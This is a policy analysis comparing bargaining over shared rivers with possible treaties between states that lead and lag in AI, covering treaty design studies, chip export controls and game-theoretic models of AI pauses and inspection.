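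Tir and Stinnett report that a treaty with all four features lowered the risk of a dispute by 71 per cent compared with a treaty that had none. Each additional feature was associated with fewer disputes, but the number of treaties that two states had signed made no difference. The risk was 91 per cent higher where one state was upstream of the other, and 40 per cent higher under severe water scarcity than when water was abundant.

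That last figure appears to be too high. The statistical model uses the odds of a dispute, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The published coefficient is −0.173 for each feature, so each feature multiplies the odds by *e*^−0.173, or about 0.84, and four features multiply them by about 0.5. A probability can't fall by a larger percentage than its odds, so four features can't reduce the probability of a dispute by more than about 50%.

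| Features in the treaty | Reported fall in the risk of a dispute | Largest fall the coefficient allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 16% |
| 2 | 42% | 29% |
| 3 | 58% | 40% |
| 4 | 71% | 50% |

Tir and Stinnett separately estimate that all four features together bring a reduction of between 37 and 56 per cent, depending on the level of scarcity. A reduction of up to about half is therefore a safer reading of their evidence. Even this relies on few examples of treaties with all four features, because few treaties provide for enforcement.

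Tir and Stinnett also conclude that these features help most where water is scarcest, but the evidence for this is weak. The coefficient measuring the difference (0.027) is smaller than its standard error (0.044), so the data are consistent with the features helping equally in wet and dry countries.

Tir and Stinnett counted disputes whether or not they concerned water, arguing that a quarrel over a river can damage relations in general. But this means fighting between India and Pakistan over Kashmir would count against the Indus treaty, even if the treaty was preventing a separate conflict over water.

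### Which features matter?

Mitchell and Zawahri (2015), in *The effectiveness of treaty design in addressing water disputes*, examined treaty features separately instead of adding them up, which would treat a data exchange and a court as equally useful. They looked only at diplomatic disagreements over rivers that cross borders. Information exchange and enforcement provisions worked best. Both were associated with fewer military confrontations and more negotiations that settled the disagreement. Enforcement provisions were also associated with better compliance once states had settled.

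Agreed enforcement may work partly by limiting retaliation. If a treaty specifies the penalty for a breach, the injured state can respond without inventing a punishment that its neighbour sees as a new offence. In the dispute over Mexico's water debt, by contrast, the United States, as the stronger state, chose its own penalty and threatened tariffs that would cost Mexico far more than the water was worth.

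States that belonged to a river basin organisation were more likely to have a militarised dispute and less open to settlement by outsiders, yet their own negotiations were more likely to produce agreements. *Conflict management of riparian disputes* (Hensel, Mitchell and Sowers, 2006), an earlier study using the same source of data, covered 1900 to 2001 and found that institutions created for a particular river reduced military conflict. The two results are compatible if "institutions" covers a wide range of arrangements and a standing organisation is not the most useful of them.

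Dinar, Katz and colleagues (2015), in *Climate change, conflict, and cooperation*, found more cooperation between states whose treaties divided water in a way that was both flexible and specific. A fixed volume is specific but may be impossible to deliver in a drought, while a promise to consult in a drought is flexible but leaves everything to be negotiated when water is scarcest. The 1996 Ganges treaty is both flexible and specific except when the river is very low. The 1944 treaty between Mexico and the United States is flexible but does not define "extraordinary drought".

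A treaty also needs officials who can carry it out. *International agreement design and the moderating role of domestic bureaucratic quality* (Karreth and Tir, 2018) found that treaty institutions do more to prevent conflict where all member states have capable civil services. A poor state may break a treaty commitment because it lacks gauges or engineers, which a court ruling would not provide.

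### States choose their own treaties

In all these comparisons, a treaty's features may be correlated with peace without causing it. States choose which features to include, and they may accept monitoring and courts only when they already expect to comply.

A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose treaty institutions have no effect on disputes, and that in any year each of 100 friendly pairs of states has a 2 per cent chance of a dispute and each of 100 hostile pairs has a 10 per cent chance. If 80 of the friendly pairs and 20 of the hostile pairs adopt institutions, the average risk is 3.6 per cent for pairs with institutions and 8.4 per cent for pairs without. A researcher who could not observe which pairs were friendly would conclude that institutions cut disputes by 57 per cent.

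The error can also make useless institutions look harmful. If 80 hostile pairs and 20 friendly pairs adopt them, they appear to more than double the risk. Tir and Stinnett argue that this is closer to what happens, because states take on the burden of institutions when they can't cooperate without them. They cite earlier work in which water-scarce states wrote more institutional features into their treaties, while a history of conflict made no difference. They also modelled treaty signing and disputes together, and still found that institutions helped.

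This only partly answers the objection. Such models can control for past wars, trade and alliances, but not for governments' private expectations, which no dataset records. A government may know, for example, that its neighbour is about to become friendlier, or that it will never need the water it is promising to release. This problem also makes the poor record of river basin organisations hard to interpret. The organisations may provoke disputes, but it is at least as likely that states create them on rivers where they already expect trouble.

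The individual cases make the evidence for information exchange more convincing than the statistics alone, because they show how it works. Satellite monitoring gave people on the Mekong time to prepare for a drop in the river, while the lack of shared data on the Nile has left Egypt and Ethiopia arguing over the cause of the 2025 floods in Sudan. Researchers know less about how most other features work. *The Effectiveness of Joint Basin Institutions in Managing International Water Disputes* (Zawahri, Schmeier and McCracken, 2025) describes the mechanism as still poorly understood, even as disputes over shared water become more common.

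### What brokers brought

A mediator can bring money, technical proposals, neutrality or pressure. The World Bank brought all four to the Indus negotiations. It raised the $900 million fund, proposed dividing the rivers, took part with both governments' consent, and pressed Pakistan over Indian hydropower.

The United States and the World Bank brought much less to the Nile talks of 2019 and 2020. The Americans had a technical proposal and could apply pressure, but Ethiopia did not regard them as neutral, and nobody offered to pay Ethiopia for the electricity it would lose. The African Union was more acceptable to Ethiopia but had neither money nor leverage over any of the three states. On the Ganges in 1976, the United Nations and the Non-Aligned Movement brought only publicity that embarrassed India, and the two countries worked out the numbers themselves.

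Money from an outsider can make agreement possible when a deal would otherwise leave at least one state worse off. In the two-state example, sharing the water produces a joint gain of 25. If sharing it also required canals that cost 30, the two states together would lose 5, and no payment between them could make both better off. An outsider who contributed more than 5 would make a deal possible. A mediator without money can only help states find an agreement whose gains already exceed its costs.

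The Indus was such a case, because neither country was willing to pay the full cost of Pakistan's new canals and reservoirs. The World Bank probably could not have succeeded in 1960 without the donors.

But money alone was not enough. India had accepted the division of the Indus rivers in principle in 1954, years before the donors committed money, and the proposal mattered because it turned much of the dispute over rights into a question of who would pay for construction. Nobody has managed this on the Nile. A grant could compensate Ethiopia for lost electricity, but it could not remove Ethiopia's fear that a fixed release would become a permanent allocation. Outside finance is unnecessary where an agreement needs no expensive works, as on the Ganges, or where the project pays for itself, as on the Columbia.

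### The statistical evidence on mediation

Bobekova conducted the first large statistical study of outsiders' role in river agreements, covering disputes in Asia and Africa from 1948 to 2007. She argues that outsiders can help with two common obstacles, private information and doubt about whether each side will keep its promises. For example, an upstream state can blame a shortage on drought, and its neighbour may have no way to check. An outsider can supply trusted measurements, expertise and aid.

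Bobekova found that outside involvement made an agreement more likely, and that diplomatic and economic methods were equally important. She defined involvement broadly, including workshops and feasibility studies as well as mediation and aid. Many river disputes can be settled without moving a country's water supply from one set of rivers to another, which the Indus settlement required. An average over all disputes therefore does not show that diplomacy could have replaced $900 million on the Indus.

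Outsiders also choose which disputes to help settle. The statistics exaggerate their influence if they prefer disputes that are nearly settled, and understate it if they go where the danger is greatest. Hensel and colleagues offer some support for the second possibility, since they found that water scarcity made both military conflict and outside attempts at settlement more likely.

Bobekova measured whether states reached an agreement, not whether they kept it. Zawahri (2009), in *Third party mediation of international river disputes*, examines what happens after an agreement by comparing the Indus with the Euphrates and Tigris. She argues that mediators' rewards and threats usually produce unstable cooperation, because each new dam creates another dispute after the mediator has left. In her view, a mediator does more good by helping the states set up an effective commission, coordinating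 donors, and overseeing the treaty's early years.

The later history of the Indus supports her argument about the limits of mediation. The World Bank had influence while the fund was paying for canals and dams. By 2016, when India and Pakistan disagreed over whether an expert or a court should hear their dispute, that money had long been spent, and the Bank could do little more than pause the proceedings. The same history is less encouraging about commissions, since the Permanent Indus Commission met for six decades but stopped after 2022.

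### The cases side by side

*Design and Change in Transboundary Freshwater Agreements* (De Bruyne, Fischhendler and Haftel, 2020) reports that most river treaties never change after states sign them. The cases in the table are therefore unusually troubled, and they are too few and too different to test a general rule. But they suggest that strength alone does not determine who pays. The stronger state was downstream on both the Columbia and the Nile. The United States paid Canada because it wanted storage that only Canada could provide, while Egypt, for most of the twentieth century, could keep its water without paying Ethiopia.

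| River | Stronger side | What the upstream side received | Broker | How the deal can end | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indus | India, upstream | Unrestricted use of three rivers, for which it also paid $174 million | World Bank | Only by a new treaty that both states ratify | India calls it suspended. A court ruled in August that it still binds India |
| Ganges | India, upstream | No payment. It keeps a share of the dry-season flow for its canal | None in 1996 | Expires after 30 years, on 12 December 2026 | No renewal or extension announced by 9 December |
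| Nile | Egypt, downstream, though Ethiopia's dam has weakened its position | Sudan: more water and 15 million Egyptian pounds in 1959. Ethiopia: nothing | None in 1959. Later the United States and the African Union | Ethiopia has never joined the 1959 treaty | Ethiopia's dam operates without agreed rules for droughts |
| Mekong | China, upstream | Nothing, since China has accepted no binding limit | None between China and the lower states | China can stop sharing data or releasing extra water when it chooses | Voluntary cooperation continues |
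| Columbia | United States, downstream | Canada: half the calculated gain in power, and $64.4 million for flood control | None | Ten years' notice ends most terms | In force. The United States paused talks on a revised treaty in March 2025 |
| Colorado and Rio Grande | United States, upstream on the Colorado | Each country receives water from the other | None | No end date | In force. Mexico has until October 2030 to make up its shortfall |
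| Syr Darya | Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan, downstream | Kyrgyzstan: fuel and electricity, often less than promised | No outsider guaranteed the fuel | The exchange lapses without a new yearly agreement | The 1998 barter has broken down. Short-term swaps of electricity for water began in November 2025 |

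## Agreements between states that lead and lag in AI

States that lead in AI and states that lag may face a bargaining problem similar to that of upstream and downstream states. A leading state has the developers with the most capable AI systems, while a lagging state's developers are behind or it has none. The leading state can limit which AI systems reach other countries, much as an upstream state can hold back water. Neither side will accept an agreement that leaves it worse off than it would be without one.

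No published study appears to compare river treaties with AI agreements. The nearest work is *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research into communities that jointly manage irrigation systems, fisheries and forests. It covers collective management but not bargaining between an advantaged state and a disadvantaged one. Researchers looking for precedents have usually turned to other treaties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) examines international security agreements, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. A comparison with rivers therefore rests on similarities between the two problems, and nobody has tested it.

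### What leading states control

Developers need large data centres full of specialised chips to train and run advanced AI. A country without them can still use the best models over the internet, but the company that runs a model, or its government, can cut off access. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the United States had nearly three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025.

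The United States uses export licences to control who receives advanced chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review some of these licences. The terms, published in the Federal Register, limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. Chinese orders also must not divert factory capacity from chips meant for American users.

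Other rules deal with indirect access. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, even at sites outside China. On 16 November, the Bureau issued an interim rule to stop customers in restricted countries from renting the chips remotely through data centres elsewhere, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI chips* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule requires licences for five more countries, which Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) lists as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

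Despite these controls, Finke estimates that the United States leads China by only about seven months. India and Pakistan took nine years to negotiate the Indus treaty, so an AI lead could pass from one country to another several times during talks of that length.

### What lagging states hold in return

China has the most to bargain with because it has a large market, its own AI programme and control over much of the world's supply of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Just Security cites China's export restrictions on rare earths as a sign that it is prepared to exploit weak points in AI supply chains. The United States is in effect upstream of China in chips and downstream of it in rare earths, just as a state can be upstream of its neighbour on one river and downstream on another.

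The United States and China have already traded suspensions of export controls. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended a rule that extended American export controls to affiliates of listed companies. This was part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. The exchange was a form of issue linkage, and each side could restore its restrictions if the other did. The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the Bureau extended it, so the exchange had the same weakness as the yearly deals on the Syr Darya, which also lapsed unless renewed.

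Chinese developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These give every lagging state a better fallback, because a government that has a copy can keep using it after a foreign company withdraws its service. The state still needs chips to run the model, and it may not have enough to train a better one.

Most lagging states have much less leverage. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes countries that depend on foreign systems and have little say in the rules for them. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, and training a leading model could cost $1 billion by 2027. These countries can offer growing markets, minerals or sites for data centres, but a leading state can often get the same things from another country, whereas Egypt could not replace the Nile.

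### A leading state with an 80 per cent chance of winning

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model whether two rival powers would join and keep an agreement on AI. The guarantees in the title are tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips, which could prove how an owner uses the chips or block forbidden uses. In the model, each state either keeps to the agreement or secretly breaks it. Once the other state detects a breach, both race without limits. The result depends on four quantities:

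- *U*(*C*), the value of cooperation to each state, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1
- *U*(*W*), the value of winning the race, on the same scale
- *P*(doom), the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI
- *P*(*W* | *D*), the chance that the state that breaks the agreement first goes on to win, if there is no catastrophe

Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state therefore keeps to the agreement if

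*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W* | *D*) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the value of winning, *U*(*W*), might be at most 1.5 and that the risk of catastrophe, *P*(doom), is at least 10 per cent. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 per cent. They think fast detection could keep the chance below that. They also state that cooperation is stable whatever the cheater's chance of winning once *P*(doom) exceeds 1/*U*(*W*), but the threshold that follows from their inequality is 1 − 1/*U*(*W*). With *U*(*W*) at 1.5, the correct threshold is one-third and theirs is two-thirds, so they understate how stable the agreement would be.

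The decision to join works the same way, except that one state starts ahead. Aarne and Petrie write that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join, for plausible values. With winning worth 1.5 and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, it narrowly would not, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it and cooperation is worth 1. It would join without a concession only if the risk were above one-sixth.

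Aarne and Petrie add that the lagging state could offer concessions to make cooperation more attractive. They do not calculate how large these would have to be, but the method from the two-state river example can be applied here. The lagging state has a 20 per cent chance of winning, so its fallback is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. It would gain 0.73 from cooperation and could concede any amount below that. The leading state needs a concession of only 0.08. If they split the joint gain evenly, the concession is 0.405, which is again half the difference between the two fallbacks.

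| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Leading state's fallback | Lagging state's fallback | Least the leading state needs | Most the lagging state can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | Nothing | 0.76 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.44 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 2.5 | 10% | 1.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

In the last row, no concession is large enough, because the two states' fallbacks are worth a total of 2.25 and cooperation is worth only 2. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that winning could be worth between 2 and 10 to a state that valued each extra unit of territory and resources equally. Whether a bargain exists therefore depends heavily on how much governments want to win, which nobody has measured.

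They also accept that a government would probably rather lose to a rival state than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the first row's fallbacks would rise to about 1.13 and 0.49. The leading state would then need at least 0.13 and the lagging state could give at most 0.51, so a deal would still be possible, but within a narrower range.

### Sharing benefits to win members

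In that calculation the lagging state makes the concession, whereas in proposals for benefit sharing, leading states offer something to those that accept common rules. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things a leading state could share: the resources for building AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; or money from company profits or taxes. The leading state could make any of these conditional on following safety standards.

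The Nagoya Protocol, an agreement on genetic resources, is a precedent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that it can be read as a deal in which developing countries provide genetic resources and receive a share of the benefits. Dinar inferred from payments between river states which of them held the right. By the same reasoning, a leading state that pays others to limit their AI programmes accepts that the others were entitled to those programmes.

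Offering access to AI's benefits may be a weak inducement or do harm. Dennis and colleagues observe that markets may spread those benefits anyway, in which case the offer adds little. Sharing could also put dangerous capabilities into more hands, and a leading state could use a country's dependence to force it into policies against its own interests. The lower Mekong states are in a similar position, since China can withdraw the data and loans it gives them. A fixed entitlement in a treaty would make a lagging state safer, but the leading state would lose an easy way to punish a breach.

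### A US-Chinese agreement and its exit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of its executive council, and other powerful states might join the council later.

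The draft limits the total number of calculations used to train a model. Developers could not use more than 10²⁴, and they would need approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴, four times the limit. Members would have to keep any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. They would also restrict research into better training methods.

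Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese pause might last a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want to bring in nearly every state, either by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or by using sanctions and export controls. Egypt and Sudan left Ethiopia out of their 1959 Nile agreement, and Ethiopia built its dam half a century later. The United States and China would have far more control over outsiders than Egypt and Sudan had, because it is hard to build an AI programme without chips from a few suppliers.

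The United States would lose its technological lead under the draft, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They accept this because they think the alternative is a race that could kill everyone. In Aarne and Petrie's terms, they put *P*(doom) so high that the leading state needs no concession. A government that put it at 1 or 2 per cent would consider the draft a large sacrifice.

Finke recommends that such limits last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing them. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a large AI data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started one. The Columbia River Treaty requires ten years' notice, which is suitable for dams but long enough for several generations of AI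 models to appear.

One drawback of a fixed period is that bargaining power shifts as it runs out, as on the Ganges. Finke adds that companies expecting the limits to lapse could prepare to expand quickly. He also suggests that a state might lawfully leave if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members, on the ground that circumstances had fundamentally changed. That seems doubtful, because the rule covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and everyone negotiating an AI agreement already foresees that a rival might catch up. This limit is partly why the rule failed to justify India's decision to hold the Indus treaty in abeyance. An explicit withdrawal clause would be safer than relying on the rule.

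### A deal before anyone knows who will win

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that some agreements are possible only while no one knows who will develop superintelligence first, because the winner would have no reason to share. Before then, the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won. Both would agree because they value a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources more than a 20 per cent chance of having everything.

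In the river example, each extra unit of water is worth less than the last, so both states can prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on all ten units. For a state with a 20 per cent chance of getting everything, the gamble is worth 10 on average, while two guaranteed units are worth 18. For a state with an 80 per cent chance, the gamble is worth 40. That state would prefer eight guaranteed units, worth 48, but would refuse an equal split, worth 37.5, because it needs at least about 5.5 units. The leading state can therefore gain from an early deal, though it will expect more than half.

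It would be hard to hold the winner to its promise. Barrett's condition for river treaties is that each state must find it worthwhile to comply year after year, and a state that no longer needs the other would not. The promise might hold if the states built limits into the technology before the race ended, for example chips that stop working unless both governments renew their permission. Aarne and Petrie discuss such controls, but a state about to win would have a strong reason to find a way around them.

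### Leicht's case against a treaty

All these proposals assume that a leading state might want an agreement. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no major AI power has an incentive to agree to terms the others could accept. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty and wants little from other countries on AI. A proposal led by China would fail without American support. Inspections would expose models and training methods that both governments guard closely. Middle powers have neither leverage nor better expertise, and the United States may suspect them of trying to slow it down so that they can catch up.

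Leicht's best evidence is how governments reacted to an American plan, since abandoned, that sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access to chips. He argues that if governments had understood what was at stake, India and the European Union would have bargained hard over their places, but they hardly bargained at all. He also thinks AI changes too fast for treaties, because each advance makes governments reconsider what they want.

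Leicht's argument is persuasive against a general treaty negotiated calmly in advance, but weaker against narrower bargains. He says himself that the United States might want concessions on manufacturing, military bases or intelligence. LeMarquand found that upstream states' reasons to cooperate also had to come from issues other than the river. The exchange of chip controls for rare earths was a bargain of this kind, but it concerned trade and did nothing to make AI safer.

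He expects agreements to follow a crisis or a change in costs. The naval powers limited their fleets in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. River states have also settled under pressure, as when India and Pakistan reached their first agreement within five weeks of the canal closure of 1948. Waiting for a crisis is riskier with AI if the first serious accident could do irreversible harm.

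### How far the comparison with rivers holds

Egypt will always be downstream of Ethiopia, but a state's lead in AI may disappear, or it may grow if the state's AI systems speed up its research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind that initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to copy as the gap closes. The leading state in this model can therefore pause for almost 12 months without losing its lead.

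Uncertainty about the lead makes MacAskill and Moorhouse's early deal possible, but it can also prevent agreement. Suppose the United States and China each believe they have an 80 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 1.5 and there is a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, each will want at least 1.08 from a deal worth only 2 in total. States that share a river agree about which of them is upstream, though they may disagree about their rights or their armies.

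Engineers can measure a river's flow, even if governments sometimes hide the figures. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could count chips and examine data centres, but computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Finke points out that models would keep improving under a fixed limit on computing power, because developers would find better data and methods. A state could therefore stay within the limit and still move ahead.

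Gan calculates how much inspection a pause would need. Each state gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from secretly advancing if the other does not respond in time, and 1 from an open race. If inspectors would catch cheating in time with probability *q*, the expected payoff from cheating is *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*). This equals the 2.5 from cooperation when *q* is about 0.32, so inspectors would need to catch about one in three cases of cheating in time to deter it.

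But they would have to catch it before the follower drew level, which becomes harder as the pause goes on. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months even while both states pause, so a state that starts cheating later advances faster. The time available to respond falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Below about 6.9 months, inspection frequent enough to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. The agreement therefore becomes unsustainable 18.9 months into a planned three-year pause. Halving the cost of inspection would extend this to 31.8 months. The figures are illustrative, but the problem applies to any pause during which countries keep building data centres, whereas the Indus treaty did not become harder to police merely because time passed.

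The states in the river example had to divide ten units of water, but a leading state can share a whole AI model and keep using it. The leading state would lose its advantage over the other, which may matter more to it than the use of the model. Chips are more like water, since a chip sold to one customer is not available to another, and the January 2026 rule treats them that way.

Leading states could enforce an agreement by exchanging in instalments, as Dombrowsky suggests, if they offered chips, money or online access, because they could stop supplying these after a breach. But they cannot take back a model's weights once another state has copied them, so a lagging state that received the weights first would have much less reason to keep its side of the bargain.

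The largest difference is that harm on a river usually travels only downstream, while harm from a loss of control over AI, or from an engineered pandemic, could also reach the state whose developers caused it. In this respect AI is more like the lakes LeMarquand describes, where every state has some reason to accept limits.

Lagging states also have leverage that downstream states lack, because an unsafe AI programme in a lagging state could harm the leading one. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both states race and 7 per cent if they first pause together for two years to research safety. But the second figure assumes that the first state to finish developing advanced AI can then end the danger from the other. If it cannot, the risk after the same pause is 79 per cent, because the follower still completes its own dangerous development later. A leading state that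 fears this outcome has a reason to help the lagging state with safety, even if it wants nothing else from that state.
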